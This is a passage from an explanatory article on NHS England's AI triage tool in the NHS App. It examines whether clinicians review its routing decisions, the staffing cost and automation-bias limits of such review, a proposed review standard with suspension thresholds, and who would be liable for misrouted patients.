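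In its July announcement, NHS England says the tool either directs patients "to the most appropriate service" or informs clinicians, which suggests that staff won't review every decision. In LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app*, the Health Secretary, James Murray, likewise says the tool directs some people to a pharmacy because they don't need a GP appointment. He doesn't mention a check by staff.

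The most explicit promise appears in a report by UKNIP, a small news site, which said clinicians would review all AI advice "during the trial" and could override it. This presumably refers to the next phase, since the report uses the future tense and the Sussex pilot was already over. The report names no official source, and the promise covers only the trial.

Ministers' answers to Parliament leave open who should review routing decisions. In *NHS*, a written answer on the tool's accuracy, Ahmed (2025) promised strict clinical safety standards, evaluation of health outcomes and continuous monitoring after deployment, but did not mention review by clinicians. Three months later, in a reply to a follow-up question, also titled *NHS*, Ahmed (2026) said that nobody had yet estimated the resources needed for monitoring. In March, in another answer titled *NHS*, Ahmed (2026) said that the pilot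 covered one area and that three more would follow by the end of the 2026/27 financial year "to inform best approach". It is unclear whether these are the London areas that NHS England announced in July.

The evidence therefore supports full review in the pilot and makes it plausible for the London phase. The only clear promise of full review for the national service is one phrase in a blog post, and the later announcement doesn't repeat it.

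A promise to review every result before it takes effect would need exceptions. For example, if a patient reports signs of a stroke at two in the morning, the app has to tell them to call 999 immediately. NHS England has apparently not published a list of the results that take effect before anyone checks them.

A national service would also need far more reviewers. Spending two minutes on each of the 8.6 million online requests that practices received in February 2026 would take about 287,000 hours, the monthly work of roughly 1,900 people at 150 hours each. Staff already read most of these requests, so much of that time isn't new. But if NHS England expects the tool to save that time, staff can't also use it to check routing decisions.

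### What officials, professions and patients want

Supporters of automation don't usually propose removing clinicians from everything at once. Visiba's Hannah Gibson, for example, has suggested automating only some pathways. Rapid Health's Smart Triage is one precedent. *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the NHS has also approved an AI physiotherapist that treats patients unsupervised. However, a physiotherapy service handles a narrower range of problems than a GP practice, where a message about indigestion may come from somebody with a heart emergency.

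Murray argues that when some patients use the app, staff have more time for those who would rather phone. Shaw and colleagues mention more consistent triage across clinicians and places as another possible benefit. That could be valuable, given how much NHS 111 clinicians differed in their decisions. But a faulty rule applied consistently would misroute every patient like Alan, rather than only those a careless nurse dealt with.

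Other official statements are more cautious. The health minister Preet Kaur Gill told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that AI "is not about replacing clinicians" (*Innovation in the NHS*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). She also called for continuous evaluation and clear accountability, because AI can change after its first assessment. She was discussing AI in the NHS generally and did not commit the NHS App to any particular form of review.

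The Royal College of Nursing has come closest to asking for full review. The College sees potential benefits in the tool but wants qualified professionals to keep the final decisions, UKNIP reports. Lynn Woolsey, the College's chief nursing officer, warned against "overstated, overly optimistic assessments" of AI's effect on productivity, according to The Next Web. She said new systems must not create bureaucracy by producing flawed work that staff have to correct. Keeping decisions with professionals can conflict with avoiding bureaucracy, because full review of a mediocre tool would create that kind of work.

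The professional bodies for GPs (RCGP) and physiotherapists (CSP) have concentrated on whether staff can use the tools safely. RCGP's response to HSSIB's 2024 investigation, *‘Technology needs to support patient care, not detract from it’*, backed HSSIB's recommendations and asked for time to learn new tools and continuing technical support. It predates the NHS App rollout and doesn't cover AI review. CSP responded to the rollout itself. It was concerned that some members and their employers lacked the confidence, skills or infrastructure to adopt the tools, but took no position on who should check the results.

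Dennis Reed of Silver Voices, a campaign group for older people, warned that patients who are in pain or confused might misreport their symptoms. These patients need a conversation more than a reviewer's second reading of the same answers. The receptionist support planned in the University of Oxford project may offer something similar. Rachel Gerrard, a lay member of the research team, wants to find out whether it works for people who struggle to describe their symptoms.

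Alamoudi and colleagues cite a study of online consultations with 16 staff and 24 patients from 14 UK practices in 2020 and 2021. Participants were open to several uses of AI, including automatic booking, provided there were clinical oversight, timely replies and continuing evaluation. This suggests that people who want oversight don't necessarily object to automation, though the study is too small and too old to show what most patients want now.

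Alamoudi and colleagues want better evidence before the tools are used more widely. They cite a review of 22 studies of AI triage, none of which used real patient data from primary care. Nineteen used real patient data from hospitals, and the other three used vignettes or interviews in primary care. They want controlled studies in GP practices that measure delayed diagnoses, avoidable emergency visits and how staff override the tools.

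The gap is slightly smaller than that count suggests, because the same article cites a machine-learning triage model for respiratory symptoms in Icelandic community clinics. Its authors are not opponents of the technology, and one of them, Benjamin Brown, leads the Patchs trial. But nobody can yet justify less checking in England by pointing to a tool's published safety record with NHS patients.

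### Is it worth checking everything?

Critics of full review have a good case that it can delay care. A patient who sends a request on Friday evening may have to wait until Monday for advice the tool could have given in seconds. The clinician who spends nearly seven hours checking results can't see patients in that time, and longer waits for appointments can also cause harm.

Reviewers find it harder to stay alert as the tool gets better. At 200 requests a day, the hypothetical tool that misses five emergencies in 10,000 requests would miss one every ten days, so a reviewer would read about 2,000 requests for each missed emergency she could catch. Automation bias makes her more likely to accept the tool's decision on that one too. In the worst case, review consists of clicking "approve", which gives everyone false reassurance and makes the reviewer look responsible.

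Reviewers can also make results worse. The same tool correctly identifies 95 emergencies and misses five. If a reviewer catches three of the five but wrongly lowers the urgency of four of the 95, six emergencies are missed instead of five. Wrongly lowering just over 3% of the correctly identified emergencies is enough to cancel out the benefit of catching 60% of the missed ones, because the tool identifies 19 emergencies for every one it misses. The risk is real, since the clinicians' urgent list at NHS 111 left out more of the patients later admitted to hospital than the call handlers' list did.

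These objections justify designing review carefully more than they justify abandoning it. A service can avoid the most dangerous delays by letting emergency advice take effect before review. It can reduce fatigue by giving reviewers fewer cases, and measure how often they approve decisions without properly checking them by planting cases with known errors. It can also let reviewers raise the urgency alone but require them to speak to the patient or get a colleague's agreement before lowering it. The fatigue objection also depends on dangerous errors being rare, which no supplier has publicly shown for NHS patients.

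The most sensible starting point is probably to choose which decisions to review based on where the tool sends the patient. Suppose that 80 of the 200 daily requests lead to emergency care or an appointment within two days. These patients will soon see a professional who can correct a mistake, so their results could take effect immediately. Another 60 patients get a later appointment, and 60 go to a pharmacy or look after themselves. Checking these 120 results takes four hours, instead of 6 hours 40 minutes for all 200, and covers the patients whose under-triage is most likely to go unnoticed.

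The service could then reduce the checks as evidence builds up. If audits and hospital data showed that the tool was reliable for coughs and sore throats, and these made up 40 of the 120 results, moving them to a sample audit would cut the daily checks to 2 hours 40 minutes. A large update to the tool would be a reason to bring the checks back for a while. This arrangement does little about over-triage, because nobody checks the emergency results before patients act on them.

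### What a review standard could specify

A contract or national standard could make these ideas mandatory. In the table, "rule" means an existing legal duty, "recommendation" means an idea published by a named body or researchers, and "inference" means an idea that follows from the evidence but apparently has no such backing. The times and numbers of cases are examples.

| Subject | What the standard could require | Status |
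|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's competence | Training on the tool, and a test with seeded cases | Training: recommendation. Test: inference |
| Time limit by urgency | A call within 15 minutes after emergency advice; a check within two hours for same-day problems and by the next working day for others | Inference |
| The patient's own words | The reviewer sees them before the tool's result | Inference |
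| Authority to override | Changing a result takes no more effort than accepting it, and managers don't penalise staff for doing so | Inference in England; the EU will require reviewers to have authority |
| Lowering urgency | The reviewer first speaks to the patient or gets a colleague's agreement | Inference |
| Independent audit | Someone outside the practice and the supplier reads a sample | Monitoring and audit logs: recommendation. Independence: inference |
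| Suspending the tool | Set error levels trigger an investigation, and worse ones switch the tool off | Investigation: recommendation. Switching off: inference |
| Notice to patients | The service contacts everyone whom a known fault may have misrouted | Rule for some serious harm; otherwise inference |
| A route to a person | Patients can reach staff without using the app | Rule for significant automated decisions; otherwise an official promise |

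Time limits for review have to be much shorter than the period in which a patient could come to harm. Patchs uses a 24-hour limit to define an emergency, so a reviewer who first opened such a request after 23 hours would leave almost no time for treatment. The limits also need to apply at night and at weekends, or the service has to close the online route when nobody can meet them, which creates the access problems that HSSIB found.

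Reviewers who see the patient's own words first can form a view before the tool influences it. This takes longer, so a service might do it only for results that send patients to a pharmacy or self-care. For high-risk borderline cases, Alamoudi and colleagues recommend a prompt marked "override required". They don't explain exactly how it would work, but requiring staff to enter their own decision would at least prevent them from accepting the tool's result with a single click.

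They suggest an investigation if sensitivity differs by more than five percentage points between groups of patients or falls below 80% in any group. In their invented example, the tool identifies 180 of 200 urgent cases (90%) among white patients in the least deprived areas, but 55 of 80 (69%) among patients from ethnic minorities in the most deprived areas. The 21-point gap is more than four times the five-point threshold.

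A standard also has to allow for chance. If the tool identifies 55 of 80 cases in one group, its true sensitivity there could plausibly be from about 58% to 78%, so it is very probably below the 80% limit. In another group in the example, the tool identifies 70 of 90 cases, or 78%. The plausible range for that group is about 68% to 85%, so the true sensitivity could be above or below the limit. A service might investigate both results but suspend the tool only for the first group, whose patients could go straight to a nurse in the meantime.

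A national threshold for suspending AI triage doesn't seem close. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* includes a research question about what kind of monitoring could inform decisions to continue or discontinue AI triage. But in the protocol for the same evaluation, Shaw and colleagues write that the evaluation does not focus on metrics and evaluation frameworks, though its findings should help those who later develop them.

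England's duty of candour requires health providers, including GP practices, to tell patients about certain incidents that caused significant harm. It doesn't clearly apply to patients whom a faulty rule has misrouted but who haven't yet come to harm, although they may have the most to gain from a phone call. If the supplier found that its tool had failed to account for discomfort on exertion, it could search its logs for everyone who had reported it and gone to a pharmacy. The practices could then contact those patients, if the logs still identified them.

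NHS England has promised to keep the traditional ways of contacting a practice, but that promise would mean little if the receptionist who answered the phone simply entered the patient's words into the same tool and read out its result. A standard should therefore require that patients can reach a member of staff who can make a different decision from the tool's.

### Who answers for a wrong route

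A patient who is harmed may sue for compensation, and a professional regulator may separately ask whether a doctor or nurse acted properly. A claim can succeed without anyone losing the right to practise. The Medical Protection Society, which indemnifies doctors, warned in June 2026 that patients could sue doctors and the NHS over mistakes made by AI tools, according to The Next Web.

Shaw and colleagues report that healthcare organisations are generally liable for clinical decisions under current rules. They say it is unclear how healthcare providers, developers and regulators would divide responsibility if tools began to route patients autonomously.

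The General Medical Council regulates doctors and the Nursing and Midwifery Council regulates nurses. Either could consider whether a clinician who approved a result had taken reasonable care. GP receptionists have no equivalent regulator, so if one accepts a wrong result, responsibility rests mainly with the practice that gave them the job and trained them for it.

The table applies these roles to four versions of Alan's case. The answers are inferences, and a court could divide the blame differently.

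| What went wrong | Who would probably have to answer first |
|---|---|
| A nurse had time to read about the stairs and still approved the pharmacy | The nurse to her regulator, and the practice as her employer |
| The practice gave the nurse two hours to check 200 results, or 36 seconds each | The practice |
| The tool ignored an answer that it should have used | The supplier |
| The commissioner introduced the tool without a safe way to check its results | The commissioner, alongside the practice |

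The commissioner's responsibility is the hardest to establish. Ahmed (2026), in *Department of Health and Social Care*, told Parliament that individual NHS trusts decide whether to adopt AI, including tools for automated decisions, and should evaluate the effects. That arrangement makes sense for a hospital that buys its own software, but GP practices aren't NHS trusts, and NHS England is introducing the NHS App tool nationally. If a practice can't refuse the tool or change its settings, it has less control over the risk than the body that chose it. The Next Web reports that Ciarán Devane, chief executive of the NHS Alliance, has asked for clarity about which parts of the technology programme will be mandatory.

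The choice of review arrangement can also affect who is blamed when something goes wrong. A supplier whose safety case relies on a clinician to check every result can blame that clinician for a missed error, even if she had no realistic chance of noticing it. If the override record showed that her screen displayed only "routine, pharmacy" and that she had 36 seconds to decide, an investigator would have good reason to examine the summary's design and the practice's staffing before criticising her judgement.
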